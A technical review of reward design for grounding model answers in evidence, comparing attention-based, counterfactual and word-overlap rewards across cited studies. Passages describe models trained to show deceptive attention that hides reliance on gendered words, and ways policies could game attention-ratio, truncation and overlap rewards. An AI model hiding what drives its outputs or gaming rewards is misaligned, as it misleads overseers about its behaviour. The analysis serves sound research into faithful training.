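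$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\alpha')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{distance}(\hat y,\hat y')\le\varepsilon$$

For many inputs, they found such weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a prediction can have several adequate explanations, so finding a second does not refute the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen their alternative weights separately for each input and inserted them into a finished network, although no network had learned to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible from the original. This was harder, though how much harder varied between datasets. When they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, the original weights were more useful than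 the ones trained to differ. On some datasets, uniform attention worked almost as well as learned attention, so there was little for attention to explain.

For training, it does not matter whether attention is the only explanation. Moving attention to the evidence just has to make answers depend on the evidence more. The technical objection offers less comfort, because an attention loss does produce a trained network, and such a network can learn misleading attention. Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They marked certain words as impermissible, such as the gendered words in a biography when the task was to predict the person's occupation, and added a penalty on the attention mass M that fell on them:

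$$R=-\lambda\log(1-M)$$

This loss reverses the −log M loss of grounded supervision, so it pushes attention away from the marked words. Attention to those words became very small, but the models still relied on them and lost little accuracy. Some models compensated with longer vectors for the marked words, as in the Lodge token example, and others carried the information through neighbouring words. People who saw the manipulated attention concluded that a gender-biased model was not using gender.

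Pushing attention towards evidence may well be more likely to change what the model uses than pushing it away from needed words, which is what the experiment did. But the experiment shows that gradient descent can move attention a long way while the model still bases its predictions on the same words.

### Attending to a passage while answering from memory

Pruthi and colleagues had to train their models to make attention differ from use, but the two can also differ in a language model that nobody has trained to mislead. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied how text-only models answer a question from an accompanying passage, and how this differs from answering from memory.

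Researchers took factual questions, such as where the Space Needle is, and altered the answer in the accompanying passage. When they replaced "Seattle" with "New York", the models answered from the passage. When they replaced it with a meaningless token such as a dash, the models answered from memory. To find the components responsible, the researchers copied a component's activations from a run on a corrupted input into a normal run and measured how much probability the original answer lost. Disrupting about ten attention heads removed nearly all the probability of an answer taken from the passage. For answers from memory, they had to disrupt more than 30 heads, and the layers between the attention layers mattered more.

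One of the heads used for reading the passage attended to the answer so reliably that Basu and colleagues could identify the source sentence from that head alone. But when the model answered from memory, the head still attended strongly to the place in the passage where the answer had been. In the Arden example, a model might produce "1931" from its earlier training while its best evidence-finding head attends to the Mill sentence. A reward for that head's attention would then give full credit to an answer that did not depend on the sentence.

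The setup limits how far the result generalizes. The head might attend to the dash because a dash is odd in place of a city, or because of its position. The experiment does not show that the head behaves the same way when the passage contains a plausible answer that the model ignores.

The same study also gives the best evidence that attention can control which source the model uses, even though strong attention from one head was not enough. When the researchers multiplied the attention to the altered token in the most important passage-reading layers, the models switched to the passage's answer on 92% of the questions they had answered from memory. Disabling the main memory components instead made them switch on 68%.

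### When a model's attention becomes the teacher

A weak link between attention and use does more damage when developers train another system on it. In attention distillation, a language model called the reader answers questions from retrieved passages, and its attention teaches the retriever which passages were useful. This saves the cost of marking evidence by hand. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling the Magic*, examined when it works, using text-only models with a one-billion-parameter reader. They score each passage by summing, over its tokens, the attention weight times the length of the value vector, which deals with part of the problem in the two-token example:

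$$p_{attn}(n)=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{t\in n}\alpha_t\lVert v_t\rVert\Big)$$

Training then pulls the retriever's own distribution over the passages towards this one. The results below are hit rates, which measure how well the top five passages cover the answer:

| Retriever | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.391 | 0.516 |
| Taught by an unadapted reader | 0.030 | 0.022 |
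| Taught by a reader first fine-tuned on the task | 0.645 | 0.643 |

Distillation with the unadapted reader nearly ruined the retriever's performance. Li and colleagues attribute this to attention that failed to mark the key information. On Natural Questions, the 5% of passage tokens closest in meaning to the answer had an average attention score of 0.039 in the original reader, 0.017 after the failed training and 0.066 after the successful training.

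It is unclear whether the reader's poor attention caused the retriever's collapse or resulted from it, because the failed run trained the two together. Once the retriever stopped finding passages with the answer, the reader had little relevant text to attend to, so its poor attention may be partly a result of the collapse. On TriviaQA, the same average rose slightly in the failed run, from 0.032 to 0.035, although the retriever collapsed there too. The hit rates are still strong evidence that developers cannot assume a model's attention marks evidence until the model has learned the task. EASE and the localization-head method are less exposed to this problem, because their boxes specify where the attention should go.

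### Rewards for looking at the image

The crudest way to train attention is to reward more of it. Two studies of vision-language models have tried this without marking any evidence.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* that the share of attention on the image fell towards zero as a model wrote out its reasoning, and that long reasoning could lower accuracy on questions about visual details. Showing the model the image again at four points in its reasoning raised average accuracy by around 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning.

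They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the share of attention on the image as an extra reward, averaged over layers. For comparison, their main method, VAPO, interrupts the reasoning at 20 random points and asks the model to judge a short claim about the image, such as whether a bus is sitting on a black trailer. If s_k is 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one, the perception reward is

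$$R_{perc}=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\Big(1.5\cdot\frac{a_k}{T}\Big)$$

where a_k is the position of the interruption and T is the length of the response, so later judgements count for more. The reward has a weight of 0.1 and applies only when the final answer is right.

| Benchmark | GRPO | With attention reward | With perception reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 48.2 | 47.6 | 53.3 |
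| LogicVista | 45.5 | 45.8 | 50.9 |
| Geometry3k | 47.3 | 46.4 | 51.3 |
| MMMU | 56.6 | 57.3 | 60.2 |
| MMStar | 58.9 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| HallusionBench | 53.2 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| Mean | 51.6 | 51.9 | 56.0 |

The attention reward raised the average score by 0.3 points (0.2 if calculated from the paper's rounded figures) but lowered the score on both geometry-heavy benchmarks. Tian and colleagues suggest that attention does not show whether the model is using what it attends to, and that increasing attention without limit may disturb what the model has learned.

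The test put the attention term at somewhat of a disadvantage. Image attention in their experiments was usually between 0 and 0.3, so with a weight of 0.1 it could add only about 0.03 to the reward, while the perception reward could add 0.1. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the attention term would hardly affect the advantages. They report only this setting.

The perception reward also relied on claims that GPT-5 wrote and labelled true or false. This extra information alone does not explain the reward's advantage. In a smaller experiment, adding the claims to the training set as ordinary questions raised the mean only from 49.0 to 49.3, while using them for the reward raised it to 51.0. But GPT-5 wrote the claims without seeing the question, so a correct judgement shows that the model can still read the image at that point, but does not show that its answer relied on the relevant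 part.

Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, narrowed the target from the whole image to its foreground. They trained two models on physics problems with diagrams, treating every pixel that was not nearly white as foreground. Their reward takes the final layer's attention, rescales it so that the least attended patch counts as 0 and the most attended as 1, and computes

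$$r=\frac{\sum_{i}\hat A_{i}F_{i}}{\sum_{i}F_{i}}$$

where Â is the rescaled attention, F is 1 on the foreground and 0 elsewhere, and the sum runs over pixels. They then average r over the tokens of the response. The paper describes r as the fraction of attention on the foreground, but the formula gives the average rescaled attention within it, which can behave quite differently. Take an image with two foreground and two background patches of equal size:

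| Attention on foreground | Attention on background | Share on foreground | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

The model that looks at the foreground less gets the higher reward, because it spreads its attention more evenly there.

Added to rewards for format and correct answers, the foreground reward raised accuracy on the training benchmark's test questions from 8.5% to 9.7% with Molmo 2, and lowered it from 18.3% to 17.1% with Gemma 4. Both changes are within the variation between training runs. Lilienthal and colleagues then ran two controls on Molmo 2. One added random noise to the attention map before scoring it, and the other kept the real attention but replaced the foreground with random patches. These are accuracies over three physics benchmarks:

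| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Format and answer only | 10.7% |
| With foreground attention | 11.5% |
| With attention to random patches, same total area | 12.1% |
| With attention to random patches, 10%, 25% or 50% of the image | 11.4% to 11.5% |
| With noisy foreground attention, three noise levels | 6.6%, 5.5%, 4.8% |

Rewarding attention to random patches worked as well as rewarding attention to the foreground, so the small gain, if it is real, did not come from teaching the model where to look. The researchers conclude from the noise control that the reward has to reflect the model's actual attention. But the control may show only that random bonuses are harmful. They make some rollouts more likely for no reason, and accuracy with them fell well below that of training with no attention reward.

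Neither study rewarded attention to annotated evidence, so neither gives much reason to avoid it. They do show that more attention to an image, or to the inked parts of it, is a poor substitute.

### Testing dependence directly

A counterfactual test measures dependence itself. For an answer y, a question Q and an input X, the drop in support when the evidence is removed is

$$s=\log\pi(y\mid X,Q)-\log\pi(y\mid X\setminus\text{evidence},Q)$$

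If deleting the Mill sentence lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.80 to 0.20, s is log 4, or about 1.39. If the model is answering from memory and the probability stays at 0.80, s is 0, no matter how much the model attended to the sentence.

This test can miss a model's use of a sentence when the model has another source for the same answer, a case philosophers of causation call overdetermination. For example, a model may read the Mill sentence and also remember the year. Removing the sentence then changes nothing, even if the model had used it, because the model can answer from memory. The same happens when a document states the fact twice. A small drop is therefore harder to interpret than a large one, which is good evidence that the model depended on the removed material. Removal can also disturb a model by making the input look strange.

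*Faithful-MR1*, the vision-language method described earlier, still rewards attention but uses a counterfactual test to decide when it should be high. At each token t of a finished response, it compares the policy's prediction from the original image with its prediction when the annotated region is masked:

$$D_t=\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\Vert\,\tilde p_t)$$

Tokens with a high D_t count as dependent on the image. The method then divides the average attention to the image at those tokens by the average at the other tokens:

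$$g=\frac{a_{dependent}}{a_{other}+\epsilon}$$

A rollout gets the attention reward if g is above 2 and the answer is right. The masking depends on annotated evidence, but attention to any part of the image counts. A policy can therefore raise g by attending less to the image when it doesn't matter. If average attention is 0.20 when the image matters and 0.12 otherwise, g is 1.7 and there is no reward. Cutting the second average to 0.09 raises g to 2.2, even though the model attends no more strongly when the image matters.

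The method computes separate GRPO advantages for correctness and attention, then adds them, weighting attention by 0.3 for the larger model and 0.1 for the smaller. Normalising the two separately keeps the attention term at its intended weight even when every rollout in a group is correct.

Before this reinforcement learning, a supervised stage trains a special token, placed ahead of the response, to attend to the annotated region. With s as the attention mass on the region, the loss is

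$$L=-0.8\log s-0.2\log(1-s)$$

which is smallest when s is 0.8. The loss therefore leaves a fifth of the attention for everything else.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 47.9 |
| VPPO | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| *Faithful-MR1* | 43.9 | 51.3 |

These scores are averages over seven benchmarks. VPPO concentrates updates on tokens that depend on the image. DynaMath, one of the seven, is close to a counterfactual test because a model gets credit only if it answers all ten visual variants of a problem correctly. The larger model scored 26.8 on it with *Faithful-MR1* and 22.2 with GRPO, and the smaller model scored 18.6 and 11.6. The comparison covers both training stages together, so the gain may come as much from the supervised attention loss as from the counterfactual reward.

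### Rewarding the drop in support

*Evidence-RL* (2026) does without attention. It criticises attention as a measure of how information is routed inside the model, which is not a direct test of whether the evidence supports the answer. Its method, Counterfactual Evidence Disentanglement, also works on vision-language models. It neutralises a region by replacing the internal vectors of its image tokens with the average of neighbouring ones, a milder change than blacking out pixels. It then does the same to several other regions of equal size, to find out how much the answer suffers from any such disturbance. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drops for those other regions, the margin is

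$$m=\tanh\left(\frac{s_{evidence}-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\right)$$

Suppose the other regions lower the log-probability by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so that μ is 0.2 and σ is about 0.1. A drop of 0.4 for the evidence region then gives a margin of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, although the answer keeps two thirds of its probability. The margin measures how much the evidence region stands out from the others, so it can be high even when the answer may depend only modestly on that region.

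The reward combines the margin with a score for the answer, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$R=R_{ans}\cdot\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\Big)+0.1\,m$$

| Answer | m = 0.5 | m = 0 | m = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.04 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

*Evidence-RL* presents correctness as the main driver of training, which is true when the margins are similar, but a right answer with a margin of −0.5 gets less reward than a wrong answer with a margin of 0. A policy that answers correctly without attending to the evidence region can therefore get less reward than one that attends to it and answers wrongly. A developer may want this in a test of grounding, but it makes the quality of the regions important. The regions here are object boxes from an existing image collection, chosen without annotating what each question requires. If the box misses the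 evidence, a right answer based on that evidence can lose nearly all its reward.

The signal also distinguished between rollouts much more often on some types of question than on others. On counting tasks, 90.0% of groups contained rollouts with the same answer but different rewards, whereas a reward for correctness would score those rollouts the same. On questions about whether an object was present, the figure was 5.0%, and in 79.0% of groups every rollout received the same reward.

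The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over nine benchmarks from 61.2 to 67.1, while the best rival, SophiaVL-R1, reached 64.0. The largest gain was on FREAK, a test of fine visual detail, where the score rose from 12.2 to 26.4, but SophiaVL-R1 reached 24.2 there without region-level counterfactuals. The compared models share a starting model but not the whole training recipe, and the rivals' scores should be treated with caution. *Evidence-RL* gives VAPO-Thinker-7B a score of 51.1 on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, while Tian and colleagues report 75.6 for their model of that name. The two papers' scores for the untrained Qwen model are within a point of each other, so the discrepancy probably comes from how they ran or graded the trained model.

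### Dependence on a document and on the reasoning

For long documents, the 2026 method LongR applies a similar test to the text a model writes, measuring how far the document raises the likelihood of each segment. The plain, unnormalised form of this information gain for a segment z is

$$I(z)=\sum_{t}\Big[\log\pi(z_t\mid X,Q,z_{<t})-\log\pi(z_t\mid Q,z_{<t})\Big]$$

LongR reports that rewarding an unnormalised gain led to verbose segments. A summed reward can increase with each added word, even if the document barely raises that word's log-probability. If the document adds 0.5 to the log-probability of each of six words, the reward is 3.0. Twenty more words that gain only 0.1 each raise it to 5.0. Dividing by length gives the shorter segment the higher reward, because its average gain is 0.5 and the longer segment's is 0.19.

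Even when normalised, information gain can reward the policy for using the wrong part of the document. The document makes "Arden Lodge closed in 1913" far more likely, so copying this distractor produces a high gain per word. Information gain measures dependence on the whole document, which makes it closer to rewarding attention to the whole image than to rewarding the use of gold evidence. The policy has to learn which sentence matters from a separate reward for the right answer.

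A model can also draw on the document in its reasoning and then ignore that reasoning when it answers. CRoS, another 2026 method, tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning by scrambling the reasoning. CRoS reports that rewarding the policy when cutting its reasoning short made the answer worse encouraged uninformative reasoning. A policy could presumably earn this reward by filling the early part of its reasoning with empty sentences and leaving everything useful to the end, where truncation would remove it. Scrambling gives this tactic less advantage because it does not specifically target the end. It still does not test whether the reasoning matches the document, so a model that misreads "1931" as "1913" and then bases its answer on the wrong date could pass.

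## How large is the accuracy gap when the two kinds of reward are compared?

No published study appears to have measured this gap directly. That would require training the same text model separately on the same questions with a cosine reward, token-level F1, and a reward for attention to the gold evidence. Hwang and colleagues compared a cosine reward with exact match but did not test a grounded reward, and most experiments on attention to evidence use images.

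The closest comparisons come from two text-only studies from 2026, neither of which involves attention. One compared a word-overlap reward with a reward for covering facts from a knowledge graph, and the other compared it with a reward for matching symbols extracted from worked solutions. The surface reward ranged from 1.5 points better to 2.6 points worse than the structured reward, and most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

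### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as a drug, the relation "may treat", and a disease. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) used a medical graph to generate multiple-choice questions. Each question comes from a path of linked triples, and the number of links, or hops, determines how many facts the model has to combine. The prompt contains only the question, so the model has to recall the facts instead of finding them in a document.

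They tried three rewards for the reasoning r that the model writes before it answers. One, for a minimum length and a step-by-step layout, often led to reward hacking. Another is the Jaccard overlap with a reference trace written by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

$$R_{sim}=\varphi\cdot\frac{|T(r)\cap T(\text{trace})|}{|T(r)\cup T(\text{trace})|}$$

Here T gives the set of distinct words in a text, and φ is a penalty for repetition. The path reward measures how much of the path P the reasoning mentions:

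$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|T(r)\cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|},\qquad R_{path}=\varphi\cdot\min\big(1.2\cdot\text{coverage}+0.3\cdot[\text{two or more matches}],\ 1.5\big)$$

The path reward is also a word-matching formula. It computes recall over the words in the path's entity names and leaves out the relations between the entities. If a path linked "Arden Mill" to "1931" by the relation "closed in", the reasoning "Arden Mill opened in 1931" would receive the full 1.5. "Arden Mill closed in 1913" would match two of the three words and receive 1.1. Kansal and Jha intended the bonus to require two distinct entities, but the formula counts words, so "Arden Mill" alone qualifies for it. Extra words do not lower the reward unless they repeat. The main difference from the Jaccard reward is that the path reward compares the reasoning with the set of facts behind the question instead of another model's account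 of them.

The experiment compared the Jaccard and path rewards on Qwen3-8B, using GRPO without any fine-tuning beforehand. Every version also included a reward of 1 for the right answer. Before GRPO, the model scored 64.98% on the 3,675 test questions.

| Training questions | Answer only | Answer and Jaccard | Answer and path | Path's lead over Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36% | 68.03% | 67.51% | −19 questions |
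| 10,000 | 67.56% | 65.74% | 64.24% | −55 questions |
| 24,660 | 70.18% | 65.77% | 68.41% | +97 questions |

The path reward gave lower accuracy than the Jaccard reward at two training sizes and higher accuracy at the largest, for an average lead of 0.2 points. Kansal and Jha conclude that the Jaccard reward encourages imitation of style over logical composition, but only the result at the largest size favours the path reward. The answer reward alone beat both at every size, by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

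The group size may explain why both extra rewards did harm. Kansal and Jha sampled only two rollouts per question. A model that is right 65% of the time gets both rollouts right or both wrong in at least 54% of groups. With only the answer reward, those groups have no effect on training. With an overlap term added, GRPO turns even a tiny difference in matching words into advantages of +1 and −1, so more than half of the updates could depend on wording alone.

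Their recommended recipe fine-tunes the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. They did not test Jaccard as the only extra reward in that recipe, so it gives no comparison between the two. It does show what the path reward added to the answer reward:

| Reward after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 79.46% |
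| Answer only (0.1 if right, −1 if wrong) | 79.54% |
| Path and answer (1 or 0) | 68.03% |
| Path and answer (0.1 or −1) | 82.20% |

The best version beats the answer reward by 2.7 points, or 98 questions. But the last two rows should have nearly the same scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so its updates depend on the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer, which is 1 in one version and 1.1 in the other. In a group of two, this changes which answer gets the higher reward only when the wrong answer's path reward is higher by between 1 and 1.1. Kansal and Jha credit the improvement to the heavier penalty for wrong answers, but such a small change is unlikely to cause a 14-point difference. The cause could be unstable training or an error in the table, since 68.03% is also the score of the Jaccard run on 5,000 questions. The 2.7-point gain is hard to trust until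 someone repeats these runs.

In the study's most striking results, reinforcement learning improved a 14-billion-parameter model trained on paths of one to three hops by 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, compared with fine-tuning alone. That comparison included no Jaccard or answer-only version. On the smaller model, the answer reward alone accounted for 8.7 of the 11.3 points that the full recipe gained over fine-tuning. The hop results are therefore evidence that reinforcement learning helped with longer chains, but much weaker evidence that the path reward did.

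### Symbols in place of words

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, ran a closer comparison, because both versions of their reward use the same reference text. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes out its reasoning for each training question. A program then reduces the teacher's reasoning and the student's to ordered lists of symbols called anchors, A_t and A_s. In mathematics, the anchors are formulas and assignments such as "x = 5". In science, they are verbs paired with their objects, or with their subjects if there is no object. The reward is

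$$R_{reason}=\frac{2\,|\mathrm{LCS}(A_s,A_t)|}{|A_s|+|A_t|}$$

This is ROUGE-L with β = 1, applied to anchors instead of words. If the output has the right format, the total reward is the answer score plus half of R_reason.

In one published example, the teacher's steps for a chemistry question are to add a methyl group, oxidise an alcohol and add a carbon unit. The student's first two steps match, but its third removes a methylene unit, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. The student also uses a different name for one reagent, but this does not lower the score because the anchor contains only the verb and its object. Both responses reach the right answer, so a reward for the answer alone would score them the same.

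To test whether the anchors matter, Li, Ji and colleagues replaced them with raw tokens and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct again. They tested it on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Converted from percentages into questions answered correctly, the results are:

| Added to the answer reward | MATH, of 500 | GPQA, of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 142 | 59 |
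| Raw tokens, in order | 142 | 58 |
| Generic markers such as "however" | 143 | 56 |
| Anchors, ignoring order (Jaccard) | 141 | 59 |
| Anchors, in order | 153 | 63 |

Rewarding overlap between anchors in order beat rewarding raw-token overlap by 11 questions on MATH and 5 on GPQA, an average of 2.37 percentage points. Neither raw-token overlap nor anchor overlap that ignored order improved on the answer reward alone.

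Both tests have few questions. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points on MATH and 4.6 on GPQA, which is larger than the gap in each case. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, but the lead on MATH would be significant at the usual 5% level only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than about 31 of the 500 problems. Li, Ji and colleagues say their results are averages of three runs. Yet every score in this comparison corresponds to a whole number of questions, which an average of three runs usually would not, so the figures may come from single runs.

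The weight on the process reward could also have created the gap. Li, Ji and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 using held-out training questions, only about 17 of them for GPQA (5% of 348). They do not report tuning the weight separately for raw tokens. When they raised the weight on the ordered anchors to 1.0, the MATH score fell to 142, the same as with raw tokens.

There is better evidence that anchors improve on the answer reward alone. Across two models, three reinforcement learning methods and four benchmarks, adding anchors raised accuracy in all 24 comparisons, by about two points on average. But the anchors have to suit the subject. When the researchers used the science extractor for mathematics and the mathematics extractor for science, accuracy was lower than with answer-only training in five of six comparisons.

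Anchors are structured, but they come from a teacher's solution and are not evidence. These test questions have no accompanying passage that the model could find or ignore, and the reward does not involve attention. The reward can also make the same errors as word overlap. Under the science rule, "Arden Mill closed in 1931" and "Arden Mill closed in 1913" would both reduce to the pair "Arden Mill, close", because the year is not the verb's object. If the correct year is 1931, the answer with 1913 would still get full credit for its reasoning, while "It shut down in 1931" would get none.

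### Gains that come with almost any reward

In the knowledge-graph study, path coverage alone and the answer reward alone each raised accuracy after fine-tuning to between 79.2% and 79.6%. When such different rewards produce nearly the same gain, the cause may be something the training runs share. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed how large such a gain can be by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five rewards, some deliberately useless, and measuring the change on MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4%.

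| What earned the reward | Gain, points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Compared with the untrained model, rewarding right answers seems to be worth 29.1 points. Compared with the coin toss, it is worth 7.7.

The Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code partly explains its gains from useless rewards. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right much more often than the others, even though nothing ran the code. Training with useless rewards raised the share to around 90% or higher. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15.0 points without any training. The Llama models and the base OLMo2 model did not write code before training, and useless rewards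 improved them little or made them worse. Even the Qwen model gained far less on the AIME 2025 contest, whose questions are newer than the model, where the four rewards not based on the right answer changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

It is harder to explain why coin tosses push the model in any consistent direction, since each rollout's average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping rule, which stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it passes a limit:

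$$\pi_{new}=(1+\varepsilon)\,\pi_{old}$$

With ε = 0.2, a token whose probability starts at 0.10 reaches the clipping limit at 0.12. A token that starts at 0.90 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restrains unlikely tokens more, which favours whatever the model already tends to write. When the researchers turned clipping off, the consistent gains disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping as the explanation for those gains.

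Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate limits on the clipping effect and conclude that it is too weak to provide a useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so such gains may not be limited to Qwen's mathematics models.

Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.60% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.80%. On a benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models.

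The prompt may also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to a version of OLMo-2 on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. A poor prompt for the untrained model may also exaggerate some gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who include *Spurious Rewards* among the claims they examine, argue that a trained model should at least beat its untrained version given a few worked examples.

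Random rewards do not always help. In *BLEUBERI*, they barely helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse. A study therefore needs its own random-reward run to measure how much of its gain depends on the reward, and neither of the two closest comparisons reports one.

### Other ways to create or hide a gap

Grading models by the same score used as the training reward can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose training on F1 teaches a model to use the reference's phrasing, and it gets the year right on 60% of questions like the Arden one. Its right answers score 1.0 and its wrong ones 0.8, for an average F1 of 0.92. A second model gets the year right on 80% of the questions but uses its own phrasing, so its right answers score 0.4 and its wrong ones 0.2, for an average of only 0.36. Lilienthal and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their vision-language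 experiments by grading the finished models with a judge from a different model family than the one that supplied the training rewards.

Extra annotation can make a grounded reward look better than it is. In the knowledge-graph study, the path reward uses the exact facts behind each question, while the Jaccard reward uses a written trace that also contains many other words. The comparison in *SPEAR* is fairer in this respect because the anchors and raw tokens come from the same text. In the localization-head experiment on images, both models received the same reinforcement learning, but only one had learned from marked regions.

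The accuracy gap also depends on which surface reward is used. When Wang, Brahman and colleagues compared formulas for FLIP, word F1 picked the best response more often than cosine similarity between whole-text embeddings did. A grounded reward could therefore be more accurate than cosine similarity but less accurate than F1.

Reward weights are hard to match because two rewards with the same range can vary by very different amounts within a group. Lilienthal and colleagues used training logs to check this for a reward that combined the correctness of a physics answer with scores for naming the right principle, giving the right unit and reasoning validly. With Molmo 2, correctness alone would have given rollouts different scores in 28% of groups, while the full reward did so in 89%. The model mostly learned the easier parts during training. The score for principles rose from 0.80 to 0.90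 and the score for units from 0.70 to 0.86, but correctness stayed near 0.06.

All of this is harder to detect with too few training runs. With that combined reward, Molmo 2's accuracy on the main physics test averaged 4.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Judged from a single run, the reward could have looked useless or nearly twice as good as it was.

### What would a decisive experiment need?

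The experiment should use text documents that contain both gold evidence and distractors. Every version of the model would get the same reward for a right answer, plus one of these:

| Extra reward | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Measures what the answer reward achieves alone |
| F1 with the reference answer | Tests word overlap |
| Cosine with the reference answer | Tests embedding similarity |
| F1 between the model's quotation and the gold evidence | Uses the evidence labels without attention |
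| Attention mass on the gold evidence | Tests attention to the right passage |
| Attention mass on a random passage of equal length | Tests whether the location matters |
| Attention scores shuffled among the rollouts | Tests whether any varying bonus has the same effect |

If rewarding attention to the gold evidence outperformed only the rewards based on cosine similarity and F1 with the reference answer, the gain might come from the evidence labels. To show that attention itself helps, the attention reward would also have to outperform the quotation reward, which uses the same labels. The random-passage control adapts one from Lilienthal and colleagues, whose reward for attention to the foreground did not outperform a reward for attention to random patches.

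Researchers should tune each reward's weight separately, using the same number of trial runs for each and questions that are not in the test set. Groups should contain at least eight rollouts, so that a trivial difference in the extra reward is less likely to decide the whole update. Researchers should also repeat the comparison on models from at least two families. *CoEM* is a good example of a matched control. Li, Wu and colleagues kept the weight of the answer reward fixed and still found that evidence feedback added 4.5 and 5.6 F1 points.

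The documents should describe invented facts, so that the models cannot answer from memory. Some questions should need one passage and others up to four, because if the argument about vanishing signals is right, rewarding evidence should help more when an answer requires more passages. A judge that supplied no rewards should grade the answers. The researchers could then change the fact that determines the answer in each document, for example from 1931 to 1937, and count how often the model's answer changes with it. This would measure how much the model relies on the evidence, separately from its accuracy.

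The test also has to be large. Suppose the true gap is two points, roughly the size that *SPEAR* reports, and two models differ in whether they get the answer right on a fifth of the questions. With n questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is about

$$\sqrt{0.2/n}$$

which is 2.0 points for 500 questions and 0.45 for 10,000. Detecting a two-point gap four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, requires a total standard error of about 0.7 points. Training runs add their own variation. *CoEM*'s standard deviations were 0.6 to 0.8 points over three runs in the published reward controls. If the figure here were one point, 10,000 questions would require about seven runs of each version. Seven versions of two models would then take 98 training runs. A smaller first experiment could keep only the answer reward, F1 with the reference answer, the quotation reward and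 attention to the gold evidence, which would take 56.
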